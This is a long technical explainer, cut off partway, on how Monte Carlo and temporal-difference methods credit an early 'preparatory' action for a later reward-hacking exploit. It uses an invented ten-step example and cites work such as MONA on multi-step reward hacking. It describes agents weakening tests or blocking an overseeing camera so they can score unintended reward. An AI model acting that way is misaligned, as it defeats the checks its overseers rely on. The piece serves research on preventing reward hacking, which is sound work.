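# Monte Carlo returns and temporal-difference bootstrapping: how reward from a late exploit reaches the early actions that enabled it

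## What is the credit problem when an early action pays off only through a later exploit?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The reward often arrives long after the actions that earned it. A chess program gets its only reward when the game ends, and a coding agent may make dozens of edits and run dozens of commands before a test suite returns a pass or a fail. Training therefore needs a rule for crediting the early actions with the late reward.

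Suppose an agent trained on a flawed reward edits a test file, or pushes a block in front of a camera that is supposed to watch its work. It gains reward later, when it submits code that the weakened tests accept, or scores a second time while the camera is blocked. The early move is a *preparatory action*, which earns little or nothing itself but makes the later move possible. The later move is an *exploit*, an action that collects high measured reward in a way the designer did not intend. Whether training makes the preparatory action more common depends on how much of the exploit's reward reaches it.

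### Episodes, returns and values

At each step t, the environment is in a *state* sₜ, the agent takes an *action* aₜ, and the environment responds with a new state and a *reward* rₜ, which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. The *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing those probabilities.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two ways that language models fit this scheme. When a model writes a single answer, each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action and the text so far is the state. When a model works with tools over many turns, each turn is an action, and the state includes files and web pages that are only partly visible to the model.

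The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward more with each step of delay. At γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

The return of a single episode depends partly on luck, so the theory works with averages. The *value* of a state, V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s], is the expected return from that state when the agent follows its policy. The *action value*, Q(s,a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. All three depend on the policy as well as the state. If the agent starts to behave differently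 at step 9, the value of its state at step 1 changes too, even though that state is the same.

The agent has to estimate these values. A *Monte Carlo method* learns from the full returns it observes. Other methods train a *critic*, a learned estimate of the value function written V̂, and use its estimate for the next state as part of the training target for the current one. This is called *bootstrapping*, and its simplest target is rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁). The Bellman equation, V(s) = E[rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁)], justifies this approach because it shows that true values satisfy the same relation on average. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) explains that a learner can start from an arbitrary guess, apply this relation repeatedly, and approach the policy's true values.

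### The credit-assignment problem

Minsky (1961) described the problem of dividing up a late reward in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, before most of these methods existed. A program that plays chess or checkers has a clear measure of success, but every win or loss results from a vast number of decisions, and he asked how to "assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions". One answer is to divide the credit equally, so that each decision in a game of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines that use this method are correspondingly weak at solving problems.

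Minsky's example of failure was a program by Friedberg that generated short programs for a simulated computer. Whenever a program succeeded, the learning rule strengthened each of its instructions separately. The machine learned some very simple tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. An instruction is worth little alone, and Minsky concluded that credit for a working program can go only to groups of instructions that function together. A preparatory action and its exploit form such a group, with the added difficulty that many irrelevant steps may lie between them.

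Minsky also described how a program could learn without waiting for the end of the game. Samuel's checkers program compared its evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached by searching some moves ahead, and could use the difference to learn after every move. This is an early form of bootstrapping. Sutton's (1984) doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the delay between actions and outcomes. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) made a distinction that still divides the field. Conventional methods learn from the difference between a prediction and the actual outcome, while temporal-difference methods learn from the difference between successive predictions.

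Pignatelli and colleagues treat credit assignment as the problem of estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. They illustrate it with a tiny problem in which the first action alone decides whether the episode earns 1 or 0. Every later action is optimal because no alternative does better, but none of them affects the outcome. An agent can therefore behave optimally without any record of which of its actions mattered. They also note that a causal measure of influence would be more reliable when circumstances change but is hard to learn, while action values are easier to learn but capture only a statistical association between actions and outcomes. Most practical methods use action values or advantages.

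The credit problem has become urgent again with language-model agents, whose training episodes now run from 10 to more than 100 turns. In one reported set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Several common training methods give every token in an episode the same advantage, so in a failed episode one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. This is close to the equal shares Minsky dismissed, although averaging over many episodes can partly correct it. Zhang counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, that change how the learning signal from an outcome reaches individual actions in language-model training. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by combining credit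 for the whole episode with credit for the single step.

### Exploits that take more than one step

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells users what they already believe. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy that achieves a high return, and at least two of its steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for that return. For example, a coding agent might weaken the tests and then submit an empty solution. Weakening the tests gains it little if it then writes an honest solution, and the empty solution would fail if the tests were sound.

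Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way that the policy could take into account. A thousand tokens written in one go are a single step under this definition, even if the training algorithm treats each token as a separate action. They expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to detect than single-step ones, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one and long strategies can lead to situations no human has seen. In their experiments with language models and a small grid world, ordinary reinforcement learning produced multi-step hacks.

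### The ten-step example

We can compare the methods on a small invented problem whose episodes have ten steps, numbered 0 to 9. At step 0 the agent either prepares, for a reward of −0.1, or skips, for a reward of 0. Its actions at steps 1 to 8 have no effect and earn no reward. At step 9 it either does the honest task, for a reward of 1, or tries the exploit, for a reward of 10 if it prepared and 0 if it did not. If the agent prepares, it passes through the *prepared states* p1 to p9; otherwise it passes through u1 to u9. The starting policy prepares with probability 0.1 and, at step 9, tries the exploit with probability 0.1 whether or not it prepared. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

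Four kinds of episode can occur:

| Step 0 | Step 9 | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Exploit | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Prepare | Honest task | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Skip | Exploit | 0.09 | 0 |
| Skip | Honest task | 0.81 | 1 |

The true values follow by working backwards from the end. From a prepared state the agent gets 10 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise:

V(p1) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

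From an unprepared state the exploit yields nothing:

V(u1) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

Since nothing happens in between, p2 to p9 also have the value 1.9, and u2 to u9 the value 0.9. At the start, preparing is worth −0.1 + 1.9 = 1.8 and skipping is worth 0.9. Weighting these by how often the policy chooses them gives

V(start) = 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.99

The advantage of preparing is therefore 1.8 − 0.99 = 0.81, and the advantage of skipping is 0.9 − 0.99 = −0.09. Every action at steps 1 to 8 has an advantage of zero. At p9 the exploit has an advantage of 10 − 1.9 = 8.1.

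So preparing is twice as good as skipping on average, but it usually returns slightly less. In nine out of ten episodes in which the agent prepares, it goes on to do the honest task and gets a return of 0.9, compared with 1 for skipping and doing the honest task. Preparing is better on average only because of the one episode in a hundred in which the agent prepares and then uses the exploit.

The advantage of preparing also depends on what the agent does later. If the agent tries the exploit with probability e whether or not it has prepared, preparing beats skipping by 10e − 0.1, which is 0.9 at e = 0.1. When e is below 0.01, preparing is worse than skipping, and the agent will learn to stop preparing under a correct method. If the policy instead learns to exploit whenever it has prepared and never otherwise, the advantage grows to 8.9.

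Discounting also weakens the link. With γ = 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for about 39 per cent of its undiscounted value, and the lead of preparing over skipping falls from 0.9 to about 0.29. When γ is below about 0.77, skipping has the higher return.

The state in the example always records whether the agent prepared, which makes the problem easier. If the agent could not tell p9 from u9, the exploit would yield 10 a tenth of the time. That averages 1, the same as the honest task, so the agent would have no reason to favour either. Real agents often face a similar problem. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action, the visible text never varies and the reward is always 1. These observations fit both a world where the action helps on average and one where it harms, so no amount of such data can determine even the sign of the credit.

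### Why the arithmetic cannot single out an exploit

Suppose we relabel the ten-step example. At step 0 a coding agent spends a little effort building a debugging tool. At step 9 it either writes a modest patch worth 1 or attempts a full repair worth 10, which succeeds only with the tool. The probabilities, values and advantages are unchanged. Any method that learns only from states, actions and rewards will make the same updates in both cases, so none of the methods compared here distinguishes an exploit from honest long-term planning.

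The difference lies in what the designer wanted, which the reward of 10 already misstates. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go specify the reward perfectly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high return could be a discovery, or a bad strategy that has reached a situation where the reward no longer matches what the designer intended. Humans cannot in general be relied on to notice when this has happened or to tell the two cases apart.

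Better credit assignment therefore strengthens both kinds of foresight. *MONA* proposes changing the agent's objective so that each action is credited only with its immediate reward, as with γ = 0, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future. In the ten-step example, if the overseer doesn't approve of preparing, then preparing is worth −0.1 and skipping is worth 0, so training discourages preparing. However, the agent also forgoes good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

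### Where the methods differ

Methods for passing reward backwards differ in the target they train on. Suppose the agent prepares and then does the honest task. A Monte Carlo method trains the estimate for preparing towards the observed return, 0.9. A bootstrapping method trains it towards −0.1 plus the critic's estimate for p1. That target is 1.8 if the critic is accurate, but −0.1 if the critic is new and always outputs zero. The same episode can therefore count as evidence for or against preparing, depending on the method and the critic.

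The values also depend on which policy the agent follows. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, distinguishes *prediction*, which estimates the return of a fixed policy, from *control*, which looks for the best policy. Under the starting policy, p1 is worth 1.9 because the agent usually passes up the exploit. If the agent had already discovered the exploit and continued with the best action it knew of, p1 would be worth 10. Rawat calls learning *off-policy* when one policy, the *behaviour policy*, produces the episodes and the learner evaluates or improves another, the *target policy*.

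Credit also depends on how estimates generalise. In the ten-step example, a table can hold a separate estimate for each state, so a visit to p9 changes only the entry for p9. A neural network has far fewer parameters than a realistic problem has states, so adjusting its estimate for one state shifts its estimates for others. This can spread the exploit's value to prepared states that the agent has never visited, but it can also blur the difference between prepared and unprepared states. A critic that could not tell them apart would give both their average value under the starting policy, 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. The bootstrapped targets would then be 0.9 for preparing and 1 for skipping, and the agent would learn to skip.

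## How do full returns credit the preparatory action?

A Monte Carlo learner waits until the episode ends and then credits its actions with the return it observed. A *policy-gradient method* uses this credit to adjust the policy directly, making the actions of a good episode more likely and those of a bad episode less likely. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) presented the classic family of these algorithms, called REINFORCE.

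### From expected return to an update rule

Write θ for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and J(θ) for the expected return of an episode. J is an average over every possible episode τ:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ) G(τ)

Training should move θ along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. Changing θ does not affect the return of any particular episode, only its probability, so ∇J = Σ_τ ∇P(τ) G(τ). The learner cannot compute this sum, because it has seen only a few of the possible episodes. But since ∇P = P ∇log P, the sum is also an average over episodes, which the learner can estimate from samples:

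∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) ∇log P(τ)]

The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

∇J(θ) = E[G(τ) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

The learner needs no model of its environment. For each action it took, it works out which change in its parameters θ would make that action more likely. It adds up these changes and multiplies the total by the return. Williams pointed out that this takes only one running total per parameter, which the learner can build up during the episode, before it knows the reward.

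He proved that the average update points along the gradient, but reported that the method is especially slow on episodes with a single final reward. He thought this unsurprising, since the method works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

### What a baseline changes

REINFORCE allows the learner to subtract a number b, called the *baseline*, from the return before it updates:

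θ ← θ + α (G − b) Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Here α is the step size. The baseline has no effect on the average update, because the probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1:

E[∇log π(a|s)] = Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = ∇Σₐ π(a|s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying by b still gives zero as long as b does not depend on the action, though b may differ from state to state.

A baseline can still make a large difference to learning. Williams considered a learner with two possible actions and rewards that are always positive. Without a baseline, every trial strengthens whichever action the learner took. Its policy moves towards the better action on average, but it follows a random walk and can get stuck on the worse one. If the baseline lies between the two rewards, every update favours the better action.

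The natural baseline for the ten-step example is the value of the starting state, 0.99:

| Episode | Probability | Return | Return minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, exploit | 0.01 | 9.9 | 8.91 |
| Prepare, honest task | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| Skip, exploit | 0.09 | 0 | −0.99 |
| Skip, honest task | 0.81 | 1 | 0.01 |

REINFORCE gives the number in the last column to all ten actions of the episode. When the agent prepares and then exploits, the preparation, the exploit and the eight irrelevant actions between them each get 8.91. When it prepares and then does the honest task, all ten actions get −0.09.

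A single episode is therefore a poor guide to which actions helped, but the update is correct on average. Preparing gets an average credit of 0.1 × 8.91 + 0.9 × (−0.09) = 0.81, which is its true advantage. An irrelevant action at step 4 of a prepared episode also gets 0.81 on average, but so does every alternative at that step. These equal credits cancel out because the actions' probabilities can't all rise together.

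The delay of nine steps does not weaken the credit. Suppose the policy has separate parameters for preparing, exploiting in p9 and exploiting in u9, each setting a probability through the logistic function. The average update to the preparing parameter is p(1 − p) times the lead of preparing over skipping, where p is the probability of preparing, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. The average update to the exploit parameter in p9 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 9 = 0.081, where the first 0.1 is the chance of reaching p9 and the 9 is the exploit's lead over the honest task. Neither formula includes the number of steps between the actions, though the two results are equal only because of the numbers chosen.

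### How many episodes the estimate needs

The drawback of this method is variance. After preparing, the agent gets 9.9 a tenth of the time and 0.9 otherwise, so its return has a standard deviation of 9 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 2.7. The average return is 0.9 higher after preparing than after skipping. To estimate the value of preparing with a standard error of 0.3, a third of that difference, the learner needs (2.7/0.3)² = 81 prepared episodes. The starting policy prepares only a tenth of the time, so this takes about 810 episodes.

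With fewer episodes, the learner may never see the agent prepare and then exploit. This happens in 1 per cent of episodes, so the probability of never seeing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, in 100 episodes and 5 per cent in 300. Without such an episode, preparing always returns 0.9. Skipping sometimes leads the agent to waste the last step on an exploit that can't work, so it also averages 0.9, and the learner has no evidence that preparing helps.

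How much a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate depends on where that variance comes from. In *Analysis and Improvement of Policy Gradient Estimation*, Zhao, Hachiya and colleagues (2011) used the baseline that minimises the variance, an average of returns weighted by the squared length of each episode's gradient term. On a small control problem with ten-step episodes, it cut the variance from 13.3 to 0.09. Every reward in that problem lies between 1 and 2, so much of each return is a constant that a baseline can remove.

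The ten-step example is much less favourable. The variance of a single episode's update to the preparing parameter is about 0.85 without a baseline, 0.64 with a baseline of 0.99, and 0.59 with the best constant baseline, which is 1.71. Nearly all of this variance comes from the rare return of 9.9. A baseline can't remove it, because that return is also the evidence needed for learning.

### What longer episodes do to the noise

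Nothing random happens between preparation and exploit in the ten-step example, but in realistic problems a lot does, and a full return includes all of that randomness. Pan and Schölkopf (2026) prove in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction Using Control Variates* that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate is the sum of the variances contributed by each segment of the episode. Discounting shrinks the contributions of later segments, and without it every segment contributes its full variance.

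Suppose each of steps 1 to 8 also gave a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true advantages would not change, but the variance of the return after preparing would rise from 7.29 to 15.29, and reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take about 170 prepared episodes instead of 81. With 80 such steps, it would take about 970 episodes.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) explain in *RUDDER* that when rewards, state transitions or the policy are random, a Monte Carlo estimate has to average over all possible futures, and that delayed rewards make this much harder. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) analyses the extreme case of independent steps, where later rewards carry no information about an earlier action and a longer horizon only adds noise to its credit. A preparatory action is the opposite case, since its whole benefit lies in a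 later reward. A learner that uses full returns treats both cases alike, because it has no advance information about which later rewards an action influenced.

Longer episodes also add noise because the learner has to credit more actions. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measure this with the *noise scale*, the variance of a single-episode gradient estimate divided by the squared length of the average gradient. When the number of episodes in a batch equals the noise scale, an unbiased estimate points roughly 45 degrees away from the true gradient, and much smaller batches give considerably worse estimates.

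If the agent in the ten-step example chooses between two equally likely actions at each irrelevant step, the noise scale of the whole gradient is about 158, compared with 68 without those steps. Each irrelevant step adds about 11, even though it has no effect on the reward. This noise does not disturb the parameter for preparing if the policy has separate parameters for every state, but it can in a neural network, where the same weights influence many actions.

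Wei and colleagues prove a general bound of the same form. If the total reward stays between 0 and 1, the variance of the full-return gradient grows at most in proportion to the number of steps H. To prove this, they expand the squared sum of the ∇log π terms. The cross terms average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias, which leaves one squared term per step. If rewards accumulate at every step, the return itself can grow with H, and the standard bounds grow with H³.

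They also measured the noise scale on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, with all reward paid at the end of the episode. Their estimator's baseline was the average return of a group of episodes from the same starting state. As the horizon grew from 5 steps to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. A 40-fold increase in horizon came with 41-fold and 28-fold increases in the noise scale, which is close to proportional. These figures come from only three horizons and a few training runs. In these tasks, the agent also meets more varied situations in longer episodes, so the number of actions may not explain all of the growth.

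Baselines reduce this growth but do not stop it. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened their episodes from 10 steps to 50, the variance rose from 13.3 to 188 without a baseline and from 0.09 to 0.55 with the optimal one. In *The Optimal Token Baseline*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute the collapse of language-model training on long tasks to exploding gradient variance, and propose a baseline computed separately for each token.

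Another standard remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that follow it, since an action cannot influence earlier rewards. This estimator is known as GPOMDP. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) reports that its variance does not depend on the horizon, while the variance of REINFORCE grows polynomially with the horizon. The bounds in Papini, Pirotta and Restelli's *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) show that this result depends on discounting. Their bound for GPOMDP stays finite for arbitrarily long episodes, but it contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

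The remedy changes little when the exploit comes late. In the ten-step example, it removes the −0.1 reward for preparation from the credit of later actions, so the exploit is credited with a return of 10 instead of 9.9. Every action is still credited with the large reward because that reward comes last.

### The 1 per cent threshold

Even a perfect estimate of the gradient can discourage preparation. Preparing gives a reward of −0.1 and raises the exploit's reward from 0 to 10. If the agent tries the exploit with probability e whether or not it has prepared, the expected return from preparing is 10e − 0.1 higher than from skipping. When e is below 0.01, this difference is negative, and a correct on-policy update makes preparing less likely. The credit is accurate, because an agent that so rarely tries the exploit loses more by preparing than it gains. Q-learning avoids this threshold once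 it has learned the exploit's value, because it values a state by the best action available there.

In general, the threshold is the reward lost by preparing divided by the reward from the exploit. If preparing loses no reward, the threshold is zero, and any chance of a later exploit makes preparing worthwhile. If preparing uses up time or risks a penalty, the agent must already exploit its prepared states fairly often before training will favour preparation.

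The threshold also depends on what the agent does when it has not prepared. Let e now be the probability that the agent tries the exploit after preparing, and u the probability that it tries after skipping preparation. The lead of preparing is then 9e + u − 0.1. If the agent has learned never to try the exploit unprepared, u = 0 and the threshold is 0.1/9, or about 0.011. If it still wastes a tenth of its unprepared episodes on the exploit, u = 0.1 and preparing breaks even at e = 0.

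### How preparation and exploit reinforce each other

Above the threshold, each of the two actions speeds up the learning of the other. With the logistic parameters used earlier, the average updates are

- for preparing: p(1 − p)(9e + u − 0.1)
- for exploiting after preparation: 9p · e(1 − e)

As the agent exploits more often, it gains more by preparing, and preparing more often gives it more chances to learn that the exploit earns reward. Under the starting policy, both updates are 0.081. One average update with a step size of 1 raises both p and e from 0.1 to about 0.108, and the next pair of updates is about 14 per cent larger. The updates keep growing until the probabilities approach 1, where the factors 1 − p and 1 − e shrink them.

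Below the threshold, preparing lowers the return on average, so p falls. The exploit still beats the honest task by 9 whenever the agent has prepared, so e keeps rising, but more slowly as prepared episodes become rarer. The outcome depends on whether e reaches the threshold before p falls so low that e almost stops rising.

Suppose the agent starts with p = 0.1 and e = u = 0.005, and follows the average updates exactly in small steps. The probability of preparing, p, falls to about 0.07 before e reaches the threshold, and then both p and e rise. If e and u start at 0.001, p falls to roughly 1 in 20,000 before it starts to rise. At that point the agent would prepare and exploit about once in two million episodes. An agent that learns from sampled episodes would in practice settle on skipping and doing the honest task, for a return of 1, and never find the strategy with a return of 9.9. Williams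 listed this susceptibility to false optima among the main disadvantages of his method.

Discounting raises the threshold to 0.01/γ⁹, because it shrinks the value at step 0 of the exploit's reward but not the reward lost by preparing. The threshold is about 0.011 at γ = 0.99 and 0.026 at γ = 0.9. The effect on the exploit depends on where the learner starts discounting. If it measures each action's return from that action onwards, the exploit keeps its full lead of 9 over the honest task, and only preparation loses credit. If it gives all ten actions a single return discounted from the start, the exploit's lead also shrinks, to about 3.5 at γ = 0.9.

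Discounting also reduces the noise from later steps, but here that doesn't make up for the weaker signal. In the version of the example with random rewards at steps 1 to 8, 170 prepared episodes were enough to reduce the standard error to a third of preparing's lead. At γ = 0.9, the same relative precision takes about 500 prepared episodes.

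## How does one-step bootstrapping carry value back, and how long does it take?

A learner that waits for the full return can credit the preparation for an exploit as soon as one episode contains both. A learner that bootstraps from the next state must first pass the exploit's value back through every state in between, which can take anywhere from one episode to thousands. The number of episodes depends mainly on the step size, the order of the updates and whether different episodes pass through the same states.

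### The TD(0) update

Sutton derived TD(0), the simplest temporal-difference method, by replacing the outcome with the next prediction in the usual rule for learning predictions from outcomes. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, then raises it to 75 per cent on Tuesday. TD(0) immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, whereas the conventional rule waits until Saturday and raises or lowers the forecast depending on whether it rained.

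When rewards can arrive at any step, the update is

V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + α[rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)]

The bracketed term is the *TD error*, δₜ, and α is again the step size. A Monte Carlo learner can use the same formula with the return Gₜ as the target, but the TD target is available after each step, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out. According to McGill University's *Lecture 8*, the TD target is only an estimate, both because it samples one possible next state and because it uses the learner's current guess at that state's value.

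In the ten-step example, suppose the learner keeps a table with one entry for each state and one for preparing at step 0, all starting at zero. The step size is 0.1. To isolate the effect of delay, every episode follows the same path, in which the agent prepares at step 0 and exploits at the end.

On the first pass, the reward of 10 raises the entry for p9 from 0 to 1. The entry for p8 stays at 0 because the learner updates it on reaching p9, before the reward arrives. On the second pass, p8 rises to 0.1 and p9 to 1.9, and on the third, p7 rises to 0.01. The reward doesn't reach the entry for preparing until the tenth pass, when it adds 10 × 0.1¹⁰, or one billionth. Until then, that entry reflects only the cost of preparing, which has lowered it to about −0.06.

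### An exact formula for the delay

Write vₖ(n) for the exploit's contribution, after n passes, to the entry k steps before p9. Then k is 0 for p9 and 9 for preparing. Each pass replaces a fraction α of an entry with the value that the next entry had before the pass:

vₖ(n) = (1 − α)vₖ(n−1) + αvₖ₋₁(n−1)

For p9 itself, the reward of 10 takes the place of the next entry.

Now imagine a coin that lands heads with probability α, tossed once per pass. There are two ways to have at least k+1 heads after n tosses. Either the last toss is tails and the earlier ones already gave k+1 heads, or the last toss is heads and the earlier ones gave at least k. This probability therefore obeys the same recursion as the table entries, which gives

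vₖ(n) = 10 × P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ k+1)

With α = 0.1, the exploit's contribution to five of the entries is:

| Passes | p9 | p8 | p5 | p1 | Preparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 2.64 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 9.66 | 5.69 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.76 | 6.79 | 5.49 |
| 150 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.99 | 9.69 | 9.40 |

The contribution reaches half its final size after 7 passes at p9, 17 at p8 and 97 at the preparatory action. Each extra step of delay adds about 1/α passes (10 here), so the time grows linearly with distance. A Monte Carlo learner with the same step size needs 7 passes at any distance.

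A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that the variance of such a running average settles at α/(2 − α) times the variance of its targets. Under the starting policy, the reward at p9 has a standard deviation of 2.7, so the entry for p9 keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.62 at α = 0.1 and 0.19 at α = 0.01. At α = 0.01, preparing needs about 970 passes to reach half its value.

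Learning is also slower when the agent doesn't prepare every time. Under the starting policy, it prepares in a tenth of episodes, and the average reward at p9 is 1.9. If n counts all episodes, the binomial formula still gives the average entries, with 1.9 in place of 10 and 0.01 in place of α. The entry for skipping gets nine times as many updates and approaches 0.9 much sooner. On average, the estimate for preparing overtakes the one for skipping only after nearly 1,000 episodes. An agent that acted on these estimates in the meantime would prepare less often, which would delay the credit further.

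### Shrinking step sizes

A step size of 1/n, where n is the number of visits to a state, makes each entry the plain average of all its past targets. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that this averaging still moves reward information back only one step at a time. The averaging also gives old targets as much weight as new ones, and for entries far from the reward, the old targets were close to zero.

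In the single-path example, the entry for p9 is correct after one pass. For the earlier entries, the coin now lands heads with probability 1/n on toss n, so the expected number of heads after n tosses is only about ln n + 0.58. The number of passes needed therefore grows roughly as eᵏ, which means each further step of delay multiplies it by about 2.7. The entry for preparing reaches half its correct value after about 8,700 passes.

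Q-learning also bootstraps and has the same problem. *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that with a step size of 1/t, the time to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the discount lets rewards matter. With a step size of 1/t^ω, where ω is between ½ and 1, the time grows only polynomially. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) gives conditions under which the expected squared error with a step size of 1/n falls no faster than 1/n^(2(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99 the exponent is 0.02, so halving the squared error at that rate takes 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as many updates. The paper proposes dividing the step size by 1 − γ, which makes it 100 times larger in this case.

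A constant step size can also be too small. In a small test problem in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021), a learner makes T updates with a constant step size below 1/((1 − γ)T), and at least 14 per cent of its initial error remains after the last update.

### When the delay is exponential

Arjona-Medina and colleagues state that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the length of the delay, which seems to contradict the ten passes per step in the example. The theorem behind their claim assumes that all action values start at zero, that the only reward comes at the end of the episode, and that the step size α is constant and below 1. Under these assumptions, the reward takes one more episode to reach each earlier action, and the first update i steps before the end is α^(i+1) times the reward.

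This matches the billionth that reaches preparing on the tenth pass. However, the theorem concerns the size of the first update. An exponentially small first update does not imply an exponentially long wait, because later updates are far larger. Around the 90th pass, a single update adds about 0.14 to the value of preparing.

The appendix acknowledges part of this, citing earlier work showing that a step size of 1/i is exponentially slow, but that TD with a fixed step size is "superquadratic" if the agent always follows the same path. The ten-step example roughly fits that description. Each pass makes ten updates, so preparing reaches half its value after 970 updates, a number that grows with the square of the delay. The appendix's stated concern is agents that take random paths, but the proof of the theorem doesn't model the randomness.

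Random paths can make the wait grow exponentially with the delay, but only if they do not rejoin. If each of p1 to p9 has two versions and chance picks one at every step, the agent visits each version half as often, and preparing reaches half its value after about 184 passes on average, instead of 97. The wait is much longer if the agent chooses arbitrarily between two actions at each of steps 1 to 8 and the state records every choice. There are then 256 versions of p9, each appearing in one pass in 256 on average. Preparing takes about 4,500 passes to reach half its value, and each further step of delay roughly doubles the wait.

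The exponential claim is therefore correct for step sizes of 1/n, and for a table of separate entries when histories keep branching. Branching histories are common because a language model's state includes all the text so far. A neural network can shorten the wait by sharing features between similar histories.

### Replaying episodes

If the learner stores its episodes, it can update each one from the last step to the first, so that the entry for p8 learns from the new value of p9, and the entry for p7 from the new value of p8. At α = 0.1 this saves few passes, because each entry still takes on only a tenth of the next one's change. For the entry k steps before p9, n backward passes have the same effect as n + k forward passes, so preparing reaches half its value after 88 passes instead of 97.

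At α = 1, one backward pass carries the whole reward to the preparatory action, while forward updates need ten passes. *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018) also combines backward updates with α = 1. In its example, the agent moves from s1 to s2, s3, s2, s3 and finally s4, where it gets a reward of 1. Updating these five transitions once each, in reverse order, is enough to find the best policy.

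Arjona-Medina and colleagues rule out α = 1 because each update would overwrite the earlier estimate, so the learner could not average over episodes. In the ten-step example, a single honest episode would reset the value of p9 from 10 to 1. This matters less if the learner keeps a separate entry for each action, because doing the honest task then leaves the exploit's entry unchanged.

*Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* gets the effect of reverse order by using each next state's value at the end of the episode. With a step size of 1/n, this cuts the wait in the single-path example from about 8,700 passes to one, because the step size on the first pass is 1. The benefit depends on finding the exploit early. If the agent first exploits on its hundredth prepared pass, the step size has fallen to 0.01, and the exploit's effect on that pass shrinks a hundredfold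 with each step back.

The learner can also replay the same episode many times. Ninety-seven forward replays of one exploiting episode leave the table in the same state as 97 new episodes would. This saves experience but not computation. But if the learner replays only that episode, the values of the prepared states approach 10, even though those states are worth 1.9 under the starting policy. To estimate the value of the current policy, the learner also has to replay honest episodes in their true proportion.

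### What an accurate critic gives the preparatory action

An *actor-critic* method trains a policy, the actor, with the help of a critic. In its one-step form, it replaces the full return in the policy-gradient update with the TD error:

θ ← θ + αδₜ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

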